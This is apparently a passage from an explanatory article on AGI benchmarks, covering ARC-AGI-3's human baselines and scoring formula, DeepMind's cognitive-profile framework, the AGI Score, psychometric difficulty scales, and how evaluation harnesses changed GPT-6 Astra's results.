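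With so few players, the results for single games are very uncertain. For example, six of the 12 people who played the game tr87 finished it. If those 12 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who could finish it would be about 25% to 75%.

### How they played

Each session lasted 90 minutes, and people got through about nine games on average. They weren't told a game's rules or goal, and didn't know that the study had anything to do with AI. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and made them stop after 30. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the level they were on.

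ARC Prize accepted only first attempts because it wants to measure how people learn something new, and a second attempt would partly measure memory. This follows from its definition of AGI, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills. It tested the public for the same reason, since the games are supposed to need no specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as that objects persist and can collide.

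The bonus unintentionally led some participants to rush through the games, dropping the hard ones to look for easy ones. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this to a misunderstanding of the incentives, but these participants may have understood them well, since an easy game paid the same $5 as a hard one. The organisation excluded the rushed sessions. This is defensible, because somebody who gives up after a minute shows little about whether people can solve a game, but it raises the human results somewhat.

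The bonus may also have made the human baseline easier for an AI to match. It rewarded people for solving many games in a limited time, whereas the benchmark scores players on using few actions. People who are short of time have a reason to try things quickly, even when another minute of thought would have saved several moves. This would raise the human action counts.

ARC Prize says that people and AI systems received identical information. The content does seem to have been the same, but people saw coloured pictures on a screen, while the standard harness gives models each picture as a grid of numbers. The limits on time and effort also differed. Models don't lose points for reasoning longer between actions, and according to Han and colleagues their official time limit is 12 hours, compared with half an hour for people. However, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human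 number of actions on a level.

The organisation introduced this cutoff because testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, but the effect may be larger, since a model stopped on the second level cannot play the later ones. When Han and colleagues relaxed the action and time limits for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a version of the test that used images, its score rose from 47% to 52%.

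### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. An action is any move, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, that the player submits to the game. For every level that the AI completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the ratio is one half and the level score is 25%. If the AI also takes 10, it scores 100%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. An uncompleted level scores 0%.

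The organisation counts actions because they make people and machines comparable. Brains and computer chips use time and energy too differently for either to be a fair measure, but people and machines have to press the same keys. Squaring the ratio penalises wasted actions more heavily. Without it, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks, which *ARC-AGI-3* treats as too generous.

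The disadvantage is that low scores are hard to interpret. A system could score 10% by playing a tenth of the games perfectly and failing at all the others, or by finishing every game with about three times as many actions as the baseline. The first system would have a much narrower ability than the second, which would be a competent but inefficient player. The pseudonymous critic momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that the score is therefore most informative for systems close to human performance. This is a fair criticism of the single number, though the organisation also publishes results for individual games, which help distinguish the two cases.

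Later levels count for more because the early ones teach the player how the game works, and somebody can occasionally pass them by luck. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, adding up to 15. A system that matches people on the first four levels but takes twice as many actions on the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 75%. If it never completes the fifth level, its score for the game can't be higher than 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average over all games.

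The score for each level is also capped, almost certainly at 115%, so that a lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result. A system reaches this cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The technical paper gives 115% in its text, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. The bracket in the formula is almost certainly misplaced, since three other sources support 115%. ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, states that a level can earn "at most 1.15". Han and colleagues apply the limit after squaring, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which describes another system for playing these games, also treats 115% as the maximum.

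A game's overall score cannot exceed 100%, so the extra 15% available on a level can only make up for a weaker level elsewhere. A system that earns 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game can use about a fifth more actions than the human baseline on the last level and still score 100%. ARC Prize's statement that an AI with a score of 100% has at least matched the human baseline on every level is therefore slightly too strong.

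### From the second-best player to the median

The formula uses one human action count for each level, and ARC Prize has changed how it chooses that count. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best of about ten first-time players. It excluded the best player to avoid basing the comparison on an exceptional run, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 14 April it switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

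Suppose ten people start a level and five complete it, using 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The old baseline is 10 and the new one is 12. An AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% under the old rule and 36% under the new one. When an even number of people complete a level, the organisation uses the higher of the two middle action counts, which it calls the upper median.

By then, nearly a million sets of results on the public games had come in, and ARC Prize used them to give two good reasons for the change. In at least one level, an early choice made blindly could rule out the shortest solution, so a tight baseline partly rewarded luck. Also, a player who was far better than the baseline on every level but one still couldn't get full marks, because the other levels couldn't make up for the bad one. Critics had also complained that the second-best of ten people was a strange choice for "human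 level", and the new rule partly addresses that complaint.

The organisation calls the effect marginal, with an increase of half a percentage point for both people and AI. A small effect on AI was almost inevitable, since the leading models were scoring below 1% at the time. The change matters more to a system in the middle of the range, as the example shows. The baseline does not change for a level that only two or three people complete, because the median player is then also the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished, so the baseline for the last level, which has the greatest weight, should be the same under both rules.

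The new baseline is still well above the typical participant because the median excludes people who never completed the level, five of the ten in the example. If they counted as slower than everyone who finished, the upper median of the ten would be a person who failed. An AI that fails a level, however, gets zero for it. The AI therefore looks worse against this baseline than it would against a typical tester, especially on the hardest levels, where the few people still counted are mostly those who understood the game.

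It is practical to ignore people who didn't finish, because they have no final number of actions to compare. ARC Prize is fairly open about this and describes the baseline as "typical proficient human performance". A score of 100% therefore means that a system was about as efficient as a typical person among those who succeeded. That is a sensible target for a test of AGI, but readers can easily confuse it with the performance of an average person.

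### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize's best-known statement about the benchmark is that humans can solve 100% of it. This is true because of how the organisation selected the games. A game was eligible only if at least two people had each completed all its levels. Otherwise it went back to its developer for changes. The final benchmark has 135 games, chosen from 414 candidates. Nobody has solved all 135, and nobody tried to in the study, where a session had time for about nine.

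Two successes among ten people is a fairly low bar, and some games will clear it by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it is about 26%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post about the previous benchmark in the series, makes this point about a similar rule. It adds that an AI could score close to 100% on such a test while the human average stayed at around 50%.

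People's results on the public games were well below 100%. ARC Prize's table lists 342 plays in total, and the player completed every level in 145 of them, or 42%. The game lp85 accounts for 54 of the plays and was harder than average, but excluding it raises the figure only to 45%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. ARC Prize writes that typically five or more people solved a game, which is true of 16 of the 25 games.

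A person's score depends on more than whether they finish, since people lose marks for extra actions and get some credit for the levels they completed before giving up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI doesn't show the calculation, and it has an interest in a low human figure. The article mainly argues that the official harness understates what OpenAI's models can do. momom2 puts the average between 40% and 80%, based on a rough reading of the charts in the technical paper.

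The table allows a rough check of OpenAI's estimate of 48% for all 25 games. For the five public games with exactly ten plays, it lists how many levels each player completed. A game score can't be higher than the weighted share of levels completed, so the players could have averaged at most 67% over these five games. The real average must be lower, because many players who completed a level needed more actions than the baseline. These games also seem to have been easier than the rest, since 56% of their players finished. OpenAI's estimate is therefore quite believable, even without the calculation.

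Astra's lead over the average person is probably larger than the gap of about 15 points between the lower of its two scores, 62.7%, and the human estimate of 48%. The human estimate is for the public games, but ARC Prize's official scores for models come from private ones, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as significantly more difficult for both humans and AI. The average tester would probably score less than 48% on the private games, but outsiders can't work out how much less because ARC Prize's open dataset of human play covers only the 25 public games.

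## Cognitive profiles in place of one number

Even a perfect human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 would only measure how well people learn unfamiliar games. A system that beat everyone at them might still miss sarcasm. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls such unevenness "jagged intelligence". Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) gives the example of models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still get elementary questions wrong.

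A *cognitive profile* is a set of scores, one for each ability tested, that are each compared with human performance. Anyone who uses a profile to argue that a system is generally intelligent has to defend the system's lowest score as well as its highest.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to build such a profile. They draw on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide human cognition into ten faculties.

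| Faculty | Example of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing speech, text or computer actions |
| Attention | Ignoring distracting information |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching somebody else |
| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions from premises |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking |
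| Executive functions | Planning, and switching to a new plan |
| Problem solving | Finding a solution in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting a social situation and responding suitably |

The last two are composites, which require several of the other eight at once. Most faculties also divide into narrower abilities. Memory, for example, includes forgetting, because a system needs to get rid of outdated information. If Heron, the invented rail planner, kept quoting last year's fares alongside this year's, it would be bad at forgetting. The difference between two faculties is sometimes small. Never taking in the new fares would be a failure of learning, while taking them in and losing them a week later would be a failure of memory.

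The first step is to test the system on many tasks for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want each task to target a particular ability, so that a bad result points to a specific weakness. To prevent contamination, the tasks should be held out, meaning that developers and the public haven't seen them. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, since a system may be unusually good or bad at, say, multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

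The second step is to give people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. It is limited to adults because many of the abilities that matter in practice develop fully only in adulthood, and it has an educational minimum because schooling usually improves these abilities. The group is wide but leaves out a large part of humanity, and a system would probably rank higher against all the world's adults.

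In the last step, the tester calculates the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. If 1,000 people take the memory tasks and the system does better than 730 of them, it is at the 73rd percentile for memory. The profile is made up of ten of these percentiles, one for each faculty. Each should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because the same model can produce very different results when it repeats a task.

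### Three example profiles

The three systems that Burnell and colleagues describe are all hypothetical. The first is below the human median on at least one faculty. They expect such a system to struggle in at least some real situations, however good it is at everything else.

The second is above the median on all ten. The paper overstates this result when it says the system can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. The system beats at least half of the people on each faculty, but not the same half each time. Many people who are below average overall are above average at something. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would be below the median on all of them, and a system just above the median would outdo only that person on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be much larger, but still less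 than half.

The third system is at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties. At most 1% of the sample does better on any one faculty, so at most 10% does better on at least one. The system therefore equals or outperforms at least 90% of the sample on every faculty, which makes the paper's statement that it can match almost anyone in the sample reasonable.

They still say this result would need further scrutiny before anybody drew conclusions from it, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. In a sample of 1,000, up to ten people could still beat the system at reasoning, and the sample probably wouldn't include a single leading mathematician. A percentile also isn't very informative if the tasks are too easy. If 5% of the people get full marks on the attention tasks, even a perfect system outperforms only 95% of the sample.

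In the caption to the example profiles, the third system instead beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. According to a footnote, this is a somewhat stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The 99th percentile is therefore probably the better choice.

### What the public competition produced

Nobody can yet fill in such a profile properly, because several faculties lack good tests and many existing tests are public. To help fix this, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, invited the public to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants had from 17 March to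 16 April to submit their tests.

One of the winners for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games in which playing well requires changing plans. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of its two designers, explains how they work. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. In one run, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, called this a critical mistake, and kept building, giving the reason "I must finish what I started". In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which others, and the answer may change during the game. Some models wasted turns rechecking what they had already learned.

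These failures are informative because the right strategy is easy to see. They look like the kind of inflexibility that a test of executive functions should detect. But Turn Bench falls far short of DeepMind's standard. The human comparison had only five people, who found the battle games quite trivial, so it can't give a percentile. Anybody can play the games online, so they aren't held out, though a private version with different rules would be easy to make. The designer also acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't closely resemble real work and doesn't show that its results stay stable when the prompts and context change.

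There is little information about the other winners. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece for people who build software without programming, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also says that commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated, but it doesn't identify the entry or examine whether the benchmark works. AI-written documentation is a reason to check a benchmark carefully, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

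In November, Google DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, with 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It measures whether a model answers simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This is useful alongside a profile because two systems can have the same average score on a faculty while one fails unpredictably at easy tasks. The benchmark comes with a further $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the leading models still fail.

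### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and his co-authors had already proposed another set of ten abilities in October 2025, and they did score real systems. *A Definition of AGI* takes its abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. The theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, in which researchers look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some extent.

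Each ability contributes at most 10% to a total called the AGI Score, and 100% means that a system has the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Because of the 10% limit, a system that is brilliant at mathematics scores no higher in it than one that is as good as a well-educated adult, and no system can reach 100% by being superhuman at only a few things.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
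|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over its predecessor, but none of them came from long-term memory or speed. Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience, such as a user's corrections, and both models scored zero on it. In February 2026, Hassabis similarly complained that current systems are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer. The retrieval score partly measures how accurately a system recalls information, so a model that makes up facts loses points.

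These figures are out of date. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores, though OpenAI had released several newer models. Neither GPT-5's scores nor Astra's results in mathematics and games establish whether Astra has the same weaknesses as GPT-5.

Rescoring a system requires judgment, because the definition specifies what the system should be able to do and testers can supplement the suggested tasks with the best ones available at the time. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this more robust than a fixed dataset, and it does make it harder for developers to train for the test. However, two careful testers could choose different tasks and arrive at different totals.

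The equal weights are also less neutral than they look. Memory makes up three of the ten categories in the AGI Score but only one of DeepMind's ten faculties, although DeepMind's separate faculty of learning partly overlaps with memory. Social understanding is a whole faculty in DeepMind's list, while the AGI Score includes theory of mind (working out what other people think and want) as one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. A system with a poor memory and good social understanding would therefore probably score higher on an average of DeepMind's faculties than on the AGI Score, even if both groups tested it perfectly. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by not combining the ten scores.

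### Two systems that both average 90%

Suppose one system scores 90% on each of the ten abilities, and another scores 100% on nine of them and zero on long-term memory storage. The ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, is 90% for both, so they would have the same AGI Score.

The two systems would perform very differently at work. The first would be slightly worse than an educated adult at everything. The second would do excellent work all day, but the next morning it would have no memory of the project, the client or the mistake you had corrected. It might be better than the first at answering unrelated questions, but few employers could use it for a job that lasts a month.

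The arithmetic mean can't distinguish them because it lets a strength in one ability fully offset a weakness in another. The *minimum*, the lowest of the ten scores, allows no such offset. The *geometric mean* lies between these extremes. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a very low score reduces it much more than it reduces the arithmetic mean.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
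|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% on nine, 1% on memory storage | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 100% on nine, 10% on memory storage | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| GPT-4, from its published scores | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, from its published scores | 57% | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean separates the first two systems, but it is too sensitive to scores near zero. Raising the second system's memory score from 0% to 1%, an improvement hardly anyone would notice, lifts its geometric mean from 0% to 63%. A tester could change the result completely by including one easier memory task.

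The minimum doesn't have this problem, but it ignores nine of the ten abilities, so a system with 10% on everything would get the same score as the one in the fourth row. The minimum also tends to be too low, because the lowest of ten uncertain measurements is often low partly by chance. If a system's true score is 90% on every ability and each measurement has a standard deviation of five points, the lowest of the ten will be about 82% on average.

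GPT-4 and GPT-5 show the problem with relying on either the geometric mean or the minimum. Both models score zero on memory storage, so their geometric means and minimums are also zero, which hides GPT-5's large improvements in mathematics and reasoning. The arithmetic mean at least reflects those improvements.

The best summary depends on the claim. The arithmetic mean is fine for tracking progress, as long as nobody reads 57% as "57% of the way to AGI", since the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first. The minimum is a closer match for the claim that a system can do whatever an educated adult can. All three measures agree at 100%, because each ability's score is capped and a system can reach the maximum only by doing well at all of them. Below 100%, they agree only when all ten scores are equal, so a developer who announces a total should also publish the ten scores.

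### Scoring questions of different difficulty

Each of those ten scores summarizes the answers to many questions. The simplest way to calculate a score is to count the right answers, but this treats very easy and very hard questions as equally informative. It also makes results from different sets of questions impossible to compare, which is why nobody could compare Heron's 79% on the new journeys with the clerks' 84% on the old ones.

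*Item response theory*, which psychologists use to analyse tests, deals with both problems by estimating the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each person. It applies to single questions an idea similar to the latent factor models that Kearns used for whole benchmarks. A common version of its basic equation is:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.72. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The higher a is, the more sharply the question separates people just above that level from people just below it. If a is 1, somebody whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If a is 3, the chance is 95%.

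To use this for Heron, the passengers' association could give a few dozen clerks a mix of old and new journeys. It could use their answers to place all the journeys on one scale of difficulty, and then convert Heron's 79% into an ability on the same scale as the clerks'. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model of this kind could give more robust scores for each faculty than adding up the results.

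The method needs many answers from a representative group, which are expensive to collect. It also assumes that a question is equally difficult for everyone. If a question is easy for people and hard for models, no single value of b is right for both, and the method's ability estimates will be misleading.

Researchers have often avoided the first limitation by using AI models instead of people as the test-takers. But then a system's score depends on which other models are in the group, and the group changes every few months as better models come out.

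### Scales based on what a question demands

Another approach describes a question's difficulty by what the question requires, before anybody has answered it. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues published ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of 18 scales for demands such as quantitative reasoning, attention, metacognition and various kinds of knowledge. A language model uses written guidelines to rate each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A request to add up 200 prices in a long, cluttered document would get a low rating for mathematics but a high one for attention.

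Rating a benchmark's questions on each kind of demand, such as attention or knowledge, shows what the benchmark really requires. A supposed test of reasoning might mostly require specialist knowledge. The ratings also help predict how a system will do on new questions, provided there is a record of which demands it has handled before. But the ratings alone don't show how a system compares with people, because most adults might manage level 3 for attention while almost nobody could manage level 3 for knowledge.

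Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fix this by tying the levels to the population of the whole world. This is a separate project from Google DeepMind's framework, which makes no such extrapolation from its sample of educated adults. Their formula for the level of a question is:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, and B is the base of the logarithm. With base 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred can, and level 3 if one in a thousand can. This scale is more useful than percentiles at the top of the range, where one person in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

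The paper uses two versions of the formula inconsistently. The older version, which it also uses to fit the scales to the data, adds half a level to every question when the base is 10. Only the simpler version matches the paper's description of level 0 as what 10% to 100% of people can do. The inconsistency doesn't affect the main calculation, which depends on how much harder questions get from one level to the next. Adding the same amount to every question doesn't change those differences.

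On the original ADeLe scales, each level up is meant to make a right answer ten times rarer among people. Romero and colleagues found that this factor varies greatly between scales, and they estimate it at about 17 for attention and about five for knowledge. If these factors compound over three levels, level 3 would mean about one person in 5,000 for attention but about one in 130 for knowledge, so comparing a model's levels on the two scales without adjusting them is misleading. After the adjustment, they report that current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other areas, compared with people.

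Some scales did much worse. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, which means that questions with higher ratings were hardly more difficult. On the social understanding scale, questions with higher ratings were easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples at the higher levels. They may be right, but for now that scale can't support a claim about human-level social ability.

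### Using a language model to estimate what the world can do

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues had to start from existing tests. These were mainly PISA for 15-year-olds, TIMSS for fourth and eighth graders, an open collection of reasoning questions called ICAR, and a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. They used only text questions.

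A language model used these groups' results to estimate what percentage of the world's population would answer each question correctly. It received the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who had taken the test and the percentage of them who had got it right. Its estimate took into account factors such as age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

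The researchers checked the method in cases where they knew the right answer. They gave the language model the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked it to estimate the result for everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by three to four percentage points on average. Assuming that the whole group did as well as the subgroup gives an average error of about seven points, so the model was useful on this test.

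On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the language model's estimates were wrong by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the raw subgroup results correlated at about 0.83. The subgroup's results were therefore a better guide than the model's estimates to which questions were harder for the whole group.

Romero and colleagues hope that better models and more data will close this gap. They may, but the check was also easier than the real task, because the subgroup was part of the group whose result the model had to estimate, and everybody in both had taken the same test. The world's population includes elderly people who never went to school and people whose languages hardly appear in language models' training data. Romero and colleagues also say that the errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance and that these models have Western and English-speaking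 biases. So the errors are probably largest for the people about whom there is least other evidence.

The formula is still a good way to express a result once somebody has measured p. Short of testing the whole world, researchers could check how far off the language model's estimates are by giving a few hundred of the questions to people in a dozen very different countries. For now, the world-population levels are educated guesses, and a claim that a system exceeds 99.9% of humanity shouldn't depend on them.

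### Whether tests for people work on machines

All these methods start from human abilities, and the main objection is that a test may measure one thing in a person and another in a machine. Psychologists test short-term memory by reading out digits for a person to repeat, and most adults can manage about seven. A language model's input contains the digits the whole time, so it may be able to copy out hundreds. Its percentile would be close to 100, but it might still lose track of who had promised what in a long negotiation. The digit test is useful in people because it helps predict how they cope with other tasks. Researchers would have to show separately that it also does this for models.

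The designer of Turn Bench raises a related worry in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. He finds it odd to say that language models have cognitive abilities, because he doubts that they have minds. Burnell and colleagues answer this well by classifying what a system can accomplish and taking no position on how it does so. A tester can therefore use their framework without deciding whether a machine has a mind. But this doesn't resolve the problem with the digits, which is about what the system can do in other situations.

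Their requirement to use several kinds of task for each faculty is more helpful here. If a model is near the 90th percentile at recalling digits, the plot of a film and a user's preferences from last month, it is reasonable to say it has a good memory. If it is at the 99th percentile for digits and the 5th for preferences, the average describes neither result. Published profiles should therefore show how much results vary within each faculty, because a large spread would suggest that the faculty isn't a single ability in machines.

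They also accept that the list may need to change. Some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and machines already have a few abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser pulses. This openness is sensible in a research programme, but it means that profiles from different years may not be comparable, and that a developer could argue after a bad result that the faculty tested was irrelevant. An outside body would have to fix the list before testing began.

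The most serious gap is that little research has compared language models' results on cognitive tests with their success at work, so nobody yet knows whether a system that rises from the 60th to the 90th percentile on executive functions becomes noticeably better at running a project. Burnell and colleagues give plausible reasons why each faculty should matter (a system that can't plan, for example, will struggle with long tasks), but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these relationships. They also recommend testing a system separately in any job it is going to do.

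The objection weakens the evidence from high scores more than the evidence from low ones. A model can reach the 99th percentile on a memory test by a method that is useless elsewhere. But if it can't do a simple task that nearly every adult can do, that is a gap in its abilities, whatever the test is supposed to measure. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that falls behind people on any one faculty clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. That is mostly right, provided the tester has ruled out a problem with the format. A model that fails a test of visual memory because it received the pictures as grids of numbers may still have a good memory.

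## How the surrounding software changes the score

A model can also do badly at a long task because the software around it deletes its reasoning after every step. OpenAI says this happened to its models on ARC-AGI-3. Keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories nearly tripled one model's score on the public games, and a similar change raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the private games from 62.7% to 99.9%.

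### What a harness controls

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. When it plays a game, it has access to its earlier moves only if the harness includes them in each new request. The people who wrote the harness therefore decide what information carries over.

Most recent models write private reasoning, then a visible reply such as "move left". On later turns, a harness can give the model both or only the replies. With only the replies, the model has a record of moving left, but not of its reason for doing so, such as checking whether a blue block was a wall.

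The history also grows with every move, and a model can read only a limited amount at once. *Truncation* removes the oldest material, while *compaction* replaces a long history with a summary. On ARC-AGI-3 the history reaches the limit quickly because each picture of the board has 64 × 64 cells. According to OpenAI, the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that is room for at most 42 pictures, and *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a single level that takes about 50 actions.

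None of this matters much in a quiz of unrelated questions, where there is nothing to remember. In a long game, a model that forgets a rule has to rediscover it, and on ARC-AGI-3 the extra actions also lower its score.

The harness also determines which tools the model has. A model that can run code can write a program to search for the shortest route through a maze. The harness determines what happens after a typing error as well. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the software tries again if a model gives an invalid answer in the structured format, so the model doesn't necessarily lose a move because of a misplaced bracket.

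### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize keeps these games from the public but has to send them to developers' servers during a test. OpenAI found the score puzzling because Sol had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers examined the attempts and saw that Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress. The harness was discarding Sol's private reasoning, so for each action Sol had to work out the game again from past moves and brief notes.

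In July 2026, OpenAI compared two harnesses on the 25 public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with one that retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. With the second harness, Sol also produced about a sixth as much text and finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI reported these scores itself, and the public games could have been in Sol's training data. But contamination would affect both runs, so the 25-point difference is more trustworthy than the 38.3%. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each setting, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction.

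The experiment also doesn't show that Sol had overtaken Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Opus 5 was scored on the semi-private games, where Sol had done worse than on the public ones. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as in the experiment, Sol would have scored only about 22% on those games.

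ARC Prize's technical paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones for both people and AI, but its testing policy, as of November 2026, states that they are harder. Sol's scores of 13.3% and 7.8% fit the paper better. If the policy is right, though, the average person might score higher on the semi-private games than the 48% OpenAI estimated for the public ones, which would make Astra's lead over that person smaller than it looks.

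### Astra's results under two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It doesn't keep private reasoning, so the model has to note anything it will need later in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra these were retained reasoning and compaction, the same two features OpenAI had tried with Sol.

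ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
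| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort affects the score much more with the Standard harness than with the Adapter, where it hardly matters. The Next Web notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If "none" really means no private reasoning, that run had no reasoning to retain, and the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from better handling of the history.

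Under the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, which is odd. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so luck may have played a part. But the difference of 17.7 points is worth almost ten of the 55 games, which seems too much for luck alone. Perhaps Astra, with private reasoning switched off, worked things out in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward. At low effort it would have reasoned privately and lost the results. This would also help explain why the run without reasoning was the most expensive of the twelve, since the model would have had to reread its long replies on later turns. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, but it publishes replays of the games, so somebody could compare the replies from the two runs.

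The differences between the Adapter runs matter much less. One game is worth 1.8 points, so 99.9% at high effort isn't meaningfully better than 98.6% at maximum effort. The six runs average 98.3%. According to The Next Web, the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run. OpenAI probably got the higher figure in the published version by choosing another run.

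More effort mostly made the tests cheaper, probably because Astra needed fewer actions and each action requires a new request. The highest-scoring Adapter run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

In the Adapter runs at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize's summary gives the 96% figure without mentioning the harness, so readers could easily assume that it applies to Astra generally. Once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

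### Comparing Astra with Sol

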